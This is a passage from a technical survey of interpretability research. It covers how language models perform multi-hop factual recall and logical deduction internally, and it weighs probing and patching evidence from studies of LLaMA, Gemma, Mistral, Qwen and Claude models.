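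Other models may rely on different components to recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models but finds that Qwen-type models concentrate factual associations more in attention.

On the GPT account, the timing problem in two-hop questions is that the signal has already passed the layers that do most of the enriching by the time the model works out who the singer is. The model may still be able to look up the second fact late, because some attention heads store facts too. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, a head's own parameters linked the subject to the answer, and in GPT-2 most of these heads were in the upper half of the network. We should therefore expect the second hop to work for some facts and fail for others.

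### Measuring each hop

Yang and colleagues tested the two hops separately in the February 2024 study that supplied the "Superstition" example. They wrote 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer", and ran them on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name, which they call the entity recall score. They then changed the description to "the singer of 'Thriller'" or "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'" and measured the score for the same name. If the model identifies the singer, the original wording should give the higher score more often than the half of cases expected by chance.

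When they changed the song, the original wording scored higher in 71%, 72% and 78% of cases at the best layer of the 7B, 13B and 70B models. When they changed the relation, the figures were 63%, 64% and 76%. A general boost to singers' names can't explain the song result, because both versions contain "singer", and a fixed link from the title to Stevie Wonder can't explain the relation result, because both contain the title. But a model that merely added these two associations would still pass both tests. The scores therefore show that the name becomes more available, but don't quite show that the model has resolved the description.

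The second-hop test asks whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder makes the model treat the two-hop prompt more like "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Let p₂ and p₁ be the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible next token after the two-hop and one-hop prompts. Then

consistency = −½ [H(p₂, p₁) + H(p₁, p₂)]

where H is cross-entropy, which is large when one set of probabilities predicts the other badly. Higher consistency means more similar predictions. The researchers nudged the hidden state x at the end of the description in the direction that raises the recall score fastest,

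x̂ = x + α ∇recall(x)

and calculated whether consistency would rise as α increased from zero. At the best layer it rose for 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts in the three models, compared with 50% in a randomly initialised network.

The first hop became more reliable as models got larger, but the second did not. When the song (or its equivalent) changed, the number of prompt types with a first-hop rate above 80% rose from 18 in the smallest model to 34 in the largest. For the second hop, that number fell from 10 to 5. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain an earlier finding that larger models know more single facts but still fail to combine about the same share of the facts they know.

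Differences between the tests may explain some of the contrast. The first-hop test compares two different prompts, which is a large change, while the second-hop test makes a tiny change at one layer and records only the direction of the effect. The second-hop test also relies on later layers reading the bridge entity in the form the logit lens detects. In the 7B model, the second-hop rate peaked at layer 30, counting from 0 to 31, so only the attention in the final layer could carry the change to the last position. That single layer would hardly be enough for the kind of recall Geva and colleagues describe.

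Both tests succeeded together on about 40% of prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance if each test succeeds half the time. In the 7B model, when the song changed, the tests individually succeeded on up to 71% and 64% of prompts. If they were independent, both would succeed on about 45% of prompts (0.71 × 0.64), and the observed peak was 46%. This comparison is rough because the individual peaks occur in different layers, but the joint rate seems to add little to the two individual rates.

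Success rates also vary widely around these averages, depending on the type of question. For prompts asking for the national anthem of the country led by a named president, the two tests succeeded together in 66% to 82% of cases across the three models. In the 70B model, up to 12 of the 52 types passed a threshold of 64%, the rate expected if two independent hops each worked 80% of the time.

### Feeding a later state into an earlier layer

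If the second hop fails because it starts too late, giving the model more layers after it finds the bridge entity should help. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Hopping Too Late* on six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. They started with 82,020 two-hop prompts and, for each model, removed any that it could still complete after they deleted part of the description. For example, if a model answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is", they excluded "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" for that model. They then compared prompts that a model answered correctly with prompts that it got wrong even though it could recall both facts separately.

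Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes, a technique that gets the model to describe one of its hidden states in words, to find when each entity appeared. The technique uses a second prompt, which contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung followed by a placeholder, "x". A hidden state from the question replaces the state at "x", and the model continues the text. If the continuation describes John Lennon, the state probably encoded him. The researchers tried each state at every layer of the second prompt and sampled three continuations for each layer, so an entity had many chances to appear. Patchscopes can detect an entity in early layers, where the logit lens often finds nothing readable.

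They looked for the bridge entity at the end of the description ("the performer of Imagine") and at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable, for questions the models answered correctly.

| Model | Layers in model | Bridge, end of description | Bridge, last token | Answer, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
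| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge entity became readable at the end of the description before the answer did at the last token. Attention knockout and two readout methods indicated that information passed between these positions, mostly in the middle layers. Biran and colleagues conclude that the lower layers find the bridge, the middle layers move it, and the upper layers look up the answer.

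Timing alone doesn't explain the failures very well. They report that the bridge generally appears later when the model answers incorrectly. In LLaMA 3 8B, the average layer where it appeared was 8.9 for correct answers and 11.9 for incorrect ones. But the difference was only 0.2 layers in LLaMA 2 7B, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge appeared slightly earlier for incorrect answers.

The researchers tested the explanation with back-patching. They ran a prompt, saved the hidden state at one position from a later layer, and ran the same prompt again with that state inserted at an earlier layer. The state then passed through the layers in between a second time. Back-patching adds no outside information about the bridge or the answer.

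Depending on the model and the position, at least one back-patch produced the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong. The figure was about 57% for LLaMA 3 70B and 32% to 36% for LLaMA 2 13B. At the last token, the patches that worked mostly moved a state from an upper layer to a lower one. This fits the timing problem, since the lower layers hold knowledge that the upper layers may lack, and a state that passes through them again can use it. The results also suggest that in many failures the model has stored both facts and has computed something useful by the end of the first pass.

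These figures count a question as repaired if any combination of source and target layer worked, so they measure what back-patching could achieve with the right choice of layers. A 32-layer model has 496 combinations in which the target comes before the source, so some repairs could be luck. The number of attempts can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 2 13B has more layers than Pythia 6.9B but recovered on far fewer questions. Trying as many patches with states from unrelated prompts would show how much the number of attempts matters. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which pair of layers to use, and they expect written reasoning to work far better.

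A successful back-patch also doesn't show what the extra layers did. They might have looked up John Lennon's spouse, using a representation of him that arrived too late the first time, or they might have strengthened a representation of "Yoko Ono" that was already present but too weak to determine the output. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because Patchscopes could already decode the correct answer at the last token in 33% to 65% of the questions that models got wrong.

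### Dallas, Texas, Austin

More direct evidence comes from changing the bridge entity. Lindsey and colleagues did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin".

They began by drawing an attribution graph, using a method from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. Individual neurons are hard to trace because they often respond to many unrelated things. The method therefore replaces the model's MLPs with a trained substitute made of units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The substitute for Haiku had 30 million features. They kept the original model's attention patterns for the prompt and added error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce.

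For a given prompt, the researchers build an attribution graph by calculating how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They then remove weak contributions, label the features by looking at other texts that activate them, and group related features by hand.

In the Dallas graph, the "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that push the model towards naming a capital. Together, these two groups activate features for saying "Austin". The same graph also contains the shortcut, a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

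The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on Haiku itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "Austin" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model produced other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it produce words that weren't capitals.

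They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features that represented California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Haiku answered with the capital of the state that the researchers had inserted, even though the prompt still contained "Dallas". This is strong evidence that Haiku can use an internal representation of a state to find its capital, and it meets the causal requirement for multi-step inference more directly than any result from the studies of layers.

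The swap doesn't show how much the ordinary answer depends on each path. The researchers chose how strongly to insert the new features, and some swaps needed a stronger insertion, particularly when the new place was not a US state. A strong enough insertion could override a shortcut that normally contributes much to the answer. Measuring each path's contribution would require weakening each one by a comparable amount and seeing how far the probability of "Austin" falls.

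Lindsey and colleagues also say that the case is not typical. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even for them the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. Their way of intervening also guarantees some of the predicted effects on intermediate features, so they give most weight to changes in the output. The Dallas case shows that two-step recall exists in a production model, but Yang and colleagues' weaker measurements on thousands of prompts are more informative about how often it happens.

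### When the answer appears before the bridge

Two-hop questions have only one intermediate step, so it is easy to find something that looks like the right order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used longer chains to test what they call the hop-aligned circuit hypothesis, that a model resolves each hop in a deeper layer than the last. Their questions came from MQuAKE, a benchmark of two- to four-hop questions that lists the intermediate facts for each. A four-hop question might ask for the capital of the country where the spouse of a book's author was born.

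They ran Patchscopes on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, using questions for which the model got both the full question and every component fact right. They looked for the first bridge entity at the last token of the subject (the book, in this example) and for the final answer at the last token of the question. These are the average layers at which each first became readable:

| Model | Hops | Questions | First bridge, subject token | Final answer, last token |
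|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. If the readings are accurate, the model can't have derived the early answer from the bridge entity, because a hidden state can draw only on earlier layers.

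The averages for two-hop questions show no inversion, which may be why earlier studies did not report it, but the answer still came first in many individual questions. Among those where Patchscopes could read both entities in Llama 3, the answer came strictly first in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. There are hints of the same pattern in Biran and colleagues' results, where the answer was readable at the last token before the bridge was in three of the six models. That finding is compatible with hop-by-hop computation, since the model could use the bridge at the earlier token position, but it shows that two-hop recall does not follow a simple sequence through the layers.

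To explain the inversion, Liu and colleagues extend Geva and colleagues' account of single facts. On their recall-and-extract account, the MLPs in shallow layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including some that belong to later hops. The words of the question can make a likely answer available at the last token before the model has found every bridge entity. Attention in deeper layers then picks out the answer from what the model has recalled. They describe the result as a mixture of routes:

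P(answer) ≈ P(hop by hop) × P(answer | hop by hop) + P(direct) × P(answer | direct) + other routes

The direct route is close to what researchers in this area call a shortcut. On this account, back-patching (putting a deep state into a shallow layer) would help by strengthening recall of the answer in that layer, rather than by giving a delayed second hop more layers to finish.

This picture is plausible, and the Dallas graph contains both kinds of route. But a mixture with adjustable weights can fit almost any order of appearance, so it needs independent evidence about the weights. Liu and colleagues looked for such evidence by adding noise to the subject, saving the resulting hidden states, and inserting them one at a time into a normal run. If the probability of the answer drops sharply, the normal state that was replaced mattered.

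In GPT-J, disturbing shallow states at the last few tokens did more damage than disturbing them at the subject, and the damage grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, disturbing the last tokens had a much weaker effect than disturbing the subject. The early signal therefore seems to matter most in GPT-J, where the answer appears after the first bridge on average, and least in Llama 3, where it appears before it. An answer that Patchscopes can read early in Llama 3 may contribute little to the model's final output. The intervention also replaces whole hidden states, so even in GPT-J it doesn't isolate the early answer from everything else in those states.

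The readings are least reliable where the inversion occurs. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes can produce random text from shallow layers, often including common names such as countries and cities, which may match an entity in the question by accident. Because the average uses the earliest match, one accidental match in a shallow layer is enough to make an entity appear earlier. If the answers to four-hop questions are more often countries or cities, this bias would grow with the number of hops. Counting how often the same readings contain the answers to other questions would be a useful check.

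Filtering out doubtful readings makes the effect smaller. When the researchers discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the original questions, the four-hop averages in Llama 3 became layer 5.76 for the answer and layer 5.93 for the first bridge, a gap of 0.17 layers. When they instead kept the most similar 10% for each question, the gap was 0.78 layers.

Patchscopes may also detect entities more easily at one token position than at the other, which complicates comparisons between them. At the subject token, the unfiltered four-hop averages still put the answer before the first bridge, at 4.64 against 5.61. With either filter, the answer comes after the bridge, at 10.26 or 6.98 against about 5.9. At the last token, the answer comes well before the first bridge under every setting, but hop-by-hop reasoning doesn't require the first bridge to be readable there.

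Only 116 four-hop questions in Llama 3 gave readings for both entities. Inversion was common among those questions, with a 95% interval of 61% to 77%, but this does not establish that it would be common in other models. GPT-J answered only 42 four-hop questions correctly and showed no inversion in the averages, with or without filtering. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test models as large as 70 billion parameters. Their results are a good reason to doubt that every model resolves every hop in layer order, but weaker evidence that the model uses the early answer.

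### Interventions on newer models

Researchers have since found better ways to read and change intermediate concepts in larger models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5. It uses the Jacobian lens, which shows what a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text.

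In one experiment the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", "nine" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, "seven" at later ones, and the next piece of the copied word at the final layers. This order is easier to interpret than the four-hop averages because it doesn't depend on comparing token positions. However, the task was arithmetic rather than recall, and the researchers read the "nine" in this example without changing it.

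The same work gives two reasons for caution about early readings. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens output was noisy and mostly uninterpretable. Layers 4 to 6 of 32, the ones in the four-hop comparison, would fall within that range, although the models and the lens are different. The work also found that the tuned lens, which learns to match a model's final output, tends to "skip ahead" to the answer on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps. A readout method can therefore show the answer in early layers even when the model computes something else first.

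Researchers can also use the Jacobian lens to swap two concepts without changing the rest of a hidden state. When Sonnet 4.5 had silently chosen soccer as its sport, swapping soccer for rugby made it output "Rugby". Across 14 categories, similar swaps brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. These trials only required the model to name the concept, which is easier than using it to look up a second fact. Suppressing all the representations the lens identifies left the model fluent but impaired its more complex internal reasoning.

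*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (November 2026) applies a related intervention to chains of facts in vision-language models. The model received an image of a national flag and had to answer a question about the country's capital, such as which administrative division contains it. This required recognising the country, recalling its capital and then recalling a fact about that capital. The researchers changed the components related to the country and excluded the final answer from the concepts they could manipulate, so that they could not simply insert the new answer.

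Across 40 such cases covering six types of question, changing the country alone could redirect the final answer, but changing the capital as well gave better control. We would expect this if the model passes a result from one step to the next but part of its representation of the original capital remains after the country is changed. That could happen because the flag is linked directly to the capital, or because the intervention missed part of the country's representation. The result is similar to the Dallas one but comes from another kind of model and a longer chain, though all 40 cases use one set of flag images.

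## Tracing facts and rules through logic problems in the prompt

Two-hop questions depend on facts stored in a model's weights, so a wrong answer may mean only that the model recalled a fact badly or too late. Logic problems avoid this difficulty when the prompt supplies everything the answer needs. For example:

"A or B implies C. D implies E. A is true. B is false. D is true. What is C?"

The letters have no meaning outside the problem, and researchers can reassign them at random, so no stored fact about C can help. A model has to find the rule in the prompt that ends in C, ignore the one that ends in E, check A and B, and conclude that C is true because A is. Hou and colleagues probed LLaMA's attention for traces of these steps on ProofWriter. Later studies intervened on the steps and measured how the answer changed.

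### Four families of attention heads

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, gave problems of this form to Mistral-7B and two of Google's open Gemma 2 models. Each prompt began with a few solved examples that showed the model how to write a short proof, such as "A is true. A or B implies C; C True." On problems with "or", Gemma-2-9B got about 83% of the proofs right and Mistral about 70%. Gemma-2-27B got 86% right on a version that also included "and".

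The researchers studied the moment just before the model writes the first letter of the proof. That letter should be A, and to produce it the model must already have found the right rule and checked the facts, with no written steps to help. If the question asks about E instead, the first letter should be D. Changing one letter of the question therefore changes every step after it, and activation patching can find the components that carry the change. For each head, they copied its output from the run that asks about E into the run that asks about C, and calculated

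effect = (d_patched − d_C) / (d_E − d_C)

where d is the model's output score for D minus its score for A. The effect is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the model switches completely to the other answer. For example, if d is −4 in the normal run about C, 4 in the run about E and −2 after the patch, the effect is 2/8, or 0.25.

Only a few attention heads had large effects. The MLPs' effects were mostly below 0.1, whereas early MLPs contribute heavily to recalling stored facts in GPT-type models.

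The researchers also patched the parts of each head separately to find out what it contributes. A head's attention weights come from comparing a query vector at the position it writes to with a key vector at each position it can read from, and the head copies value vectors. Patching the query or keys changes where a head attends, and patching the values changes what it copies. The researchers used these results to sort the important heads into four families. The table gives an example of each, with its average share of attention in Gemma-2-9B, not counting attention to the solved examples.

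| Family | Gemma-2-9B | Writes to | Attends to | Share | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | layer 19, head 11 | the letter asked about | the conclusion of the matching rule | over 85% | layer 12, head 9 |
| Rule-moving | layer 23, head 6 | the last token | the letter asked about | about 50% | layer 13, head 11 |
| Fact-processing | layer 26, head 12 | the last token | the sentence with the relevant fact | about 60% | layer 16, head 12 |
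| Decision | layer 30, head 9 | the last token | the correct first letter | about 80% | layer 19, head 8 |

In the worked problem, the rule-locating head attends from the "C" in the question to the "C" that ends "A or B implies C", and stores information about that rule at the question's "C". The rule-moving head carries this information to the last token, the fact-processing head attends to "A is true", and the decision head selects "A". The families overlap somewhat in depth. In Gemma-2-9B, rule-locating heads appear in layers 19 to 23 and fact-processing heads in layers 24 to 26.

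### Testing the circuit

Patching single heads shows which ones are necessary for the answer. To test whether the four families are also sufficient, Hong and colleagues let 13 heads in Gemma-2-9B compute normally on the original question and froze the rest at their values from the run on the other question. With every head frozen, the model answered the other question as strongly as it normally answers the original. With the 13 heads free, its preference for the right letter recovered to 94% of the normal level. The figure for Mistral was 98%.

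All four families of heads had to be left unfrozen. Freezing the fact-processing heads as well cut the recovery in Gemma to 17%, and freezing any of the other families left the model preferring the wrong letter. These results don't show whether this circuit is the only valid description of the computation.

The sufficiency test leaves out much of the network. The two prompts are identical up to the letter in the question, so the hidden states over the rules and facts are the same in both runs, and freezing heads there changes nothing. The test therefore can't show how the model encodes the rules and facts, only how it uses them after the question appears. The test also left the MLPs unfrozen. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that lower layers may do important processing that their method doesn't capture.

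This matters for the claim that the models reason "lazily", doing little with the rules and facts until they reach the question. If a model worked out both C and E in advance, the components responsible would behave identically in the two runs, and patching would miss them. The circuit goes back to the rules and facts after the question, which is better evidence for laziness because this step would be unnecessary if the answer were ready. That makes the claim plausible but doesn't rule out some preparation.

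Two narrower tests give stronger evidence about the order of steps. In one, the researchers swapped the positions of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged. They then copied only the attention keys at the rules' positions from the swapped prompt into a normal run, so that a head locating C's rule would be directed to the wrong place. Replacing the keys used by the rule-locating heads did the most damage, and in Gemma the model's preference moved from A towards D. Changing an intermediate result, the choice of rule, therefore shifted the answer while the prompt stayed the same, which is the kind of dependence that multi-step inference requires.

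In the other test, they made A false and B true, so that the proof should begin with B. Copying the keys over the facts into one group of four heads in layer 16 of Mistral moved the answer about a third of the way to B. This group includes the fact-processing heads, and no other group had a comparable effect. Copying the decision heads' keys had no such effect, but copying their queries did, so the truth values seem to reach the decision heads through the fact-processing heads.

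Without this test, there would be little evidence that Mistral uses the facts. It answered 96% of questions about the simple rule correctly, but only 70% of those about the "or" rule. A model that found the "or" rule but picked A or B without using the facts would write a correct first letter half the time when only one is true, and every time when both are.

It's less clear that the smaller models apply the rule. They were given only "or" problems in this analysis, so they could choose a true premise of the right rule without using the word "or". Gemma-2-27B was given both operators, so it had to use the operator to choose correctly. For example, when A is true and B is false, a proof from "A and B implies C" should begin with B, because the false premise leaves C undetermined. The researchers swapped "and" with "or" and found two heads in layer 23 that attend to the operator and strongly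 influence the decision heads. This is the best evidence in the study that a model uses the content of a rule as well as its location, although limited computing power made the analysis of the 27B model less thorough. Gemma-2-27B's circuit was also less sequential, with some fact-processing heads affecting the output directly rather than through the decision heads.

### Small models that merge the steps

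A model can also solve these problems without following ordered steps. Hong and colleagues also trained small transformers only on a longer version of the task, with an extra rule in each chain. The smallest model to reach 100% accuracy had three layers with three heads each and no MLPs.

When the question was about the chain without an operator, a simple classifier applied after the second layer could read the first letter of the proof at the question's letter with over 97% accuracy. The third layer mostly copied that letter to the output. For the chain with an operator, the first two layers produced a partial answer. If the operator was "or", the classifier's guess at this point was always a variable that the facts made true, but not necessarily one from the right chain. If the operator was "and", the guess was always a false variable. The third layer then identified the two variables at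 the start of the chain and combined them with this partial answer.

This model does part of its work on the facts before choosing variables, the reverse of the order in Gemma and Mistral. A search for cleanly separated stages could miss inference in a model like this one, which never makes a mistake. The contrast also suggests that the order in the larger models comes from their training, since the logic of the problem doesn't require it.

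### Facts early, expressions later

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for stages across a wider range of problems. Their 11 rules are laws of Boolean logic, such as De Morgan's law that "not (A and B)" is equivalent to "not A or not B". In their format, the first half of the worked problem would become "A is True, B is False, C = (A or B). C is", and the model would have to answer "True" or "False" immediately. About half the problems take two steps, because the model must first find the value of an intermediate variable. They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

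They divided each prompt into three blocks: the facts, the expression and the closing query ("C is"). One layer at a time, they replaced the attention and MLP outputs over a whole block with their average over the prompt, then measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell relative to the incorrect one. Ablating the facts had the largest effect in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the query in late layers. The first few layers mattered for every block, so the results show a relative order of effects, not sharp boundaries between stages.

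The order in which the facts, expression and query had their effects across the layers might simply have followed their order in the text. As a control, the researchers repeated the analysis with the expression before the facts. The effects of the facts came one or two layers later, and those of the expression and query a few layers earlier, but their order stayed the same in all four models.

The choice of problems weakens the evidence for Llama and Mistral. Each problem came in two versions that had opposite answers and usually differed in one truth value. To study successful reasoning, the analysis included only the pairs that a model got right in both versions. Random guessing would get both right for a quarter of the pairs. With the facts first, Llama got both right for 38.4% and Mistral for 35.1%, compared with about 76% for the Qwen models.

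A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model solves a share s of the pairs and guesses at random on the rest. For Llama,

s + (1 − s)/4 = 0.384

which gives s ≈ 0.18. On this assumption, lucky guesses would make up just over half of the pairs that the analysis kept for Llama, compared with about a tenth for Qwen3-8B. Actual errors aren't coin tosses, and a model that leans towards "True" would have fewer lucky pairs, so this estimate is probably pessimistic. But the Qwen results are clearly the more reliable evidence about how models reason.

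The head ablations support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads: splitting heads, which attend to the commas between statements; transmission heads, which gather information within a block; and fact-retrieval heads, which attend to "True" and "False". When the prompt gave the facts first, removing the 64 most important fact-retrieval heads from Qwen3-14B reduced the correct answer's lead in probability by 0.74, whereas removing 64 heads from outside the three groups increased it by 0.04. The results were less clear in two other models. In Llama, the effects of removing each group were hard to tell apart, and in Mistral, removing heads from outside the groups also seriously harmed performance.

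### Why the two orders differ

Hong and colleagues found that models locate the rule before they process the facts, whereas Chen and colleagues found that facts matter earliest. The experiments measure different events, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

| | Hong and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | two, one of them irrelevant | one expression, or two linked ones |
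| Change made | a different letter in the question | a block averaged out at one layer |
| What an effect of the facts shows | later tokens read the facts | the model is encoding the facts where they stand |
| What an effect of the query shows | the question selects a rule | the final tokens prepare the answer |
| Output | first letter of a proof | "True" or "False" |

The main difference is between encoding a fact and reading it. A model has to represent "A is true" at the tokens that state it before a head at the end of the prompt can use it. Averaging out the facts block in an early layer disrupts this encoding. The fact-processing heads in Gemma and Mistral later read the encoded facts.

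Chen and colleagues' results include both events. When they patched hidden states from one version of a problem into the other, the truth values had the largest effect in early layers but still had some effect in late ones, particularly on harder problems. The fact-retrieval heads they found in Qwen3-8B were most numerous in the middle to late layers, roughly where we would expect them based on the Gemma circuit.

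The word "query" also refers to different things. In the worked problem, the query "C" determines which of two rules the model needs. When a prompt has only one expression, the model has nothing to choose between, and the closing "C is" mainly marks where the answer should go. A late effect in such a prompt is more like the effect of Hong and colleagues' decision heads than that of their rule-locating heads.

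Both sets of results fit a single sequence in which the model encodes the rules and facts where they appear in the prompt, uses the question to find the relevant rule, reads the facts that the rule mentions, and produces an answer. This sequence is also compatible with the stage hypothesis, because the model can locate a rule without applying it, and it still reads the facts before making the decision that depends on them.

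The studies' findings may still conflict on how much a model does before it reaches the question. In Chen and colleagues' prompts with the facts first, patching the expression's last token in the middle layers shifted the answer. That token comes before "C is", so the model had already combined something from the facts with the expression. This is more early work than Hong and colleagues' account suggests, although delaying it would have little benefit when the prompt contains only one expression. Adding an irrelevant second expression would test whether the model still does this work early when only the question determines which result is needed. Mistral-7B would be a natural model to test first, since both groups studied versions of it.

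### Choosing premises in a written proof

In longer proofs, a model must also decide which inference to make next. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, studied this in models that write each step in symbolic notation. The model keeps a list of statements known to be true. At each step, it picks one or two of them as premises, names a rule that applies, and adds the conclusion to the list. If the worked problem had the simpler rule "A implies C", the list would start with A and D, and the first step could use A to add C.

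The study first identified difficult tokens, defined as those predicted with a probability below 0.8. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Phi-4 and two Qwen3 models, most of these tokens involved choosing a premise, deciding whether to stop adding premises, or choosing a rule. The study then changed a fact, a rule or the search strategy in the solved examples, and patched attention heads from the original prompt into the altered one. Patching at the changed text identified heads that read the information, and patching just before the difficult token identified heads that use it.

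Reading heads were in earlier layers than decision heads in all four models. Among the decision heads, those that match rule conditions to known facts came first, in the middle layers. Next came heads that follow the search strategy, then those that select the premise and the rule, and finally those that end the selection of premises. Another kind of patching traced information from particular reading heads to the decision heads that received it. In Llama, for instance, rule conditions passed from heads in layers 11 and 12 to a head in layer 19.

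This resembles Hong and colleagues' order. In the written proof, the premise comes before the rule, but the model has to identify which rules a premise could satisfy before it can choose a premise sensibly. The order of the text is therefore a poor guide to the order of the computation. The layer order is not a direct record of it either, because the model makes these decisions at different tokens, each with its own forward pass. A head in layer 15 that helps with one token and a head in layer 20 that helps with a later one needn't be parts of the same sequence.

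Nguyen and colleagues also set the outputs of the heads they had identified, about 3% of the total, to zero. The models then got almost no proof steps right on the researchers' own problems, where Qwen3-8B had started at about 65% and Llama at about 50%. Removing a random 3% of heads did much less damage. Accuracy also fell on two established logic benchmarks. Phi-4 dropped to 44.6% on ProntoQA, which has two possible answers, and to 29.2% on ProofWriter, which has three, no better than guessing. The models still wrote in the right notation, so the errors weren't simply due to losing the format.

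The heads also contribute to tasks other than deduction. Removing all of them lowered scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, more than removing random heads did. Several heads in Llama attend to facts, rules and rule conditions, so the heads' roles overlap more than the four families in the worked problem suggest.

### Syllogisms and the influence of belief

Letters are convenient for experiments, but most reasoning concerns things a model already has associations with. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, compared syllogisms about such things with syllogisms about letters, such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", which should end in "C". They counted an answer as correct if GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) scored "C" higher than "B". Its accuracy on this form was 67%.

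The researchers found the circuit by replacing the second "B" with a new letter, which breaks the link between the premises, and patching in activations from the intact version. In this circuit, heads in the earlier layers first push the model toward the wrong answer, "B", by repeating "All A are B". Other heads detect that "B" has occurred twice, and a head in layer 11 uses this information to suppress "B". Later heads then move "C" to the last position. When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the model performed as well as before. When they did the same to the heads in the circuit, performance fell.

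Here the answer depends on an intermediate result, but that result is "B has appeared twice", not a statement that follows from the premises. A rule as simple as "don't repeat the repeated term" would produce the same behaviour. Kim and colleagues say that the mechanism differs from the way human experts apply rules of inference. They tested only valid forms. An invalid argument such as "All A are B. All C are B" would be a good test, because "B" is repeated there too but nothing follows about whether all A are C. GPT-2 scored at least 60% on four of the 15 forms, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four. On eight forms, though, the model preferred the wrong term more often than not, which we wouldn't expect from a general ability to apply logical rules.

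The researchers then replaced the letters with words. Some syllogisms had true premises ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal"), and others had false ones ("All pilots are people. All people are blond"). Removing the circuit hurt performance on both kinds. Keeping only the circuit restored much of the performance when the premises were true but not when they were false, so the model must rely on heads outside the circuit when the premises are false.

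To measure the influence of the words themselves, the researchers replaced only the subject ("men" or "A") with another term. The choice between the other two terms shouldn't depend on the subject. With letters, the average lead of the correct answer over the middle term didn't change (a drop of 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.64). With words, the lead fell by 0.66, about three times its original size, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong term. The effect varied widely (a standard deviation of 1.27), so some substitutions must have made little difference or even helped.

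Kim and colleagues interpret this as knowledge from pretraining contaminating the logical circuit through additional heads. The swap shows that word associations affect the answer, but it doesn't show which heads carry them. The effect of false premises on accuracy differs between models. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 99% with true premises and 90% with false ones, and Llama-3.2-1B scored 81% and 70%. Pythia-1B scored higher with false premises (43%) than with true ones (31%), but both scores were below the 50% expected from guessing.

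## What probes and interventions can and cannot establish

Researchers infer that a model holds some information when a probe can decode it from a hidden state, and that the model depends on that information when an intervention changes the answer. Either inference can be wrong even in a careful experiment.

### What a probe may learn by itself

A probe may learn the task itself during training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters. They trained probes to name each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. They compared this with a control task that gave each distinct word one of the same 45 labels at random. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe should succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word.

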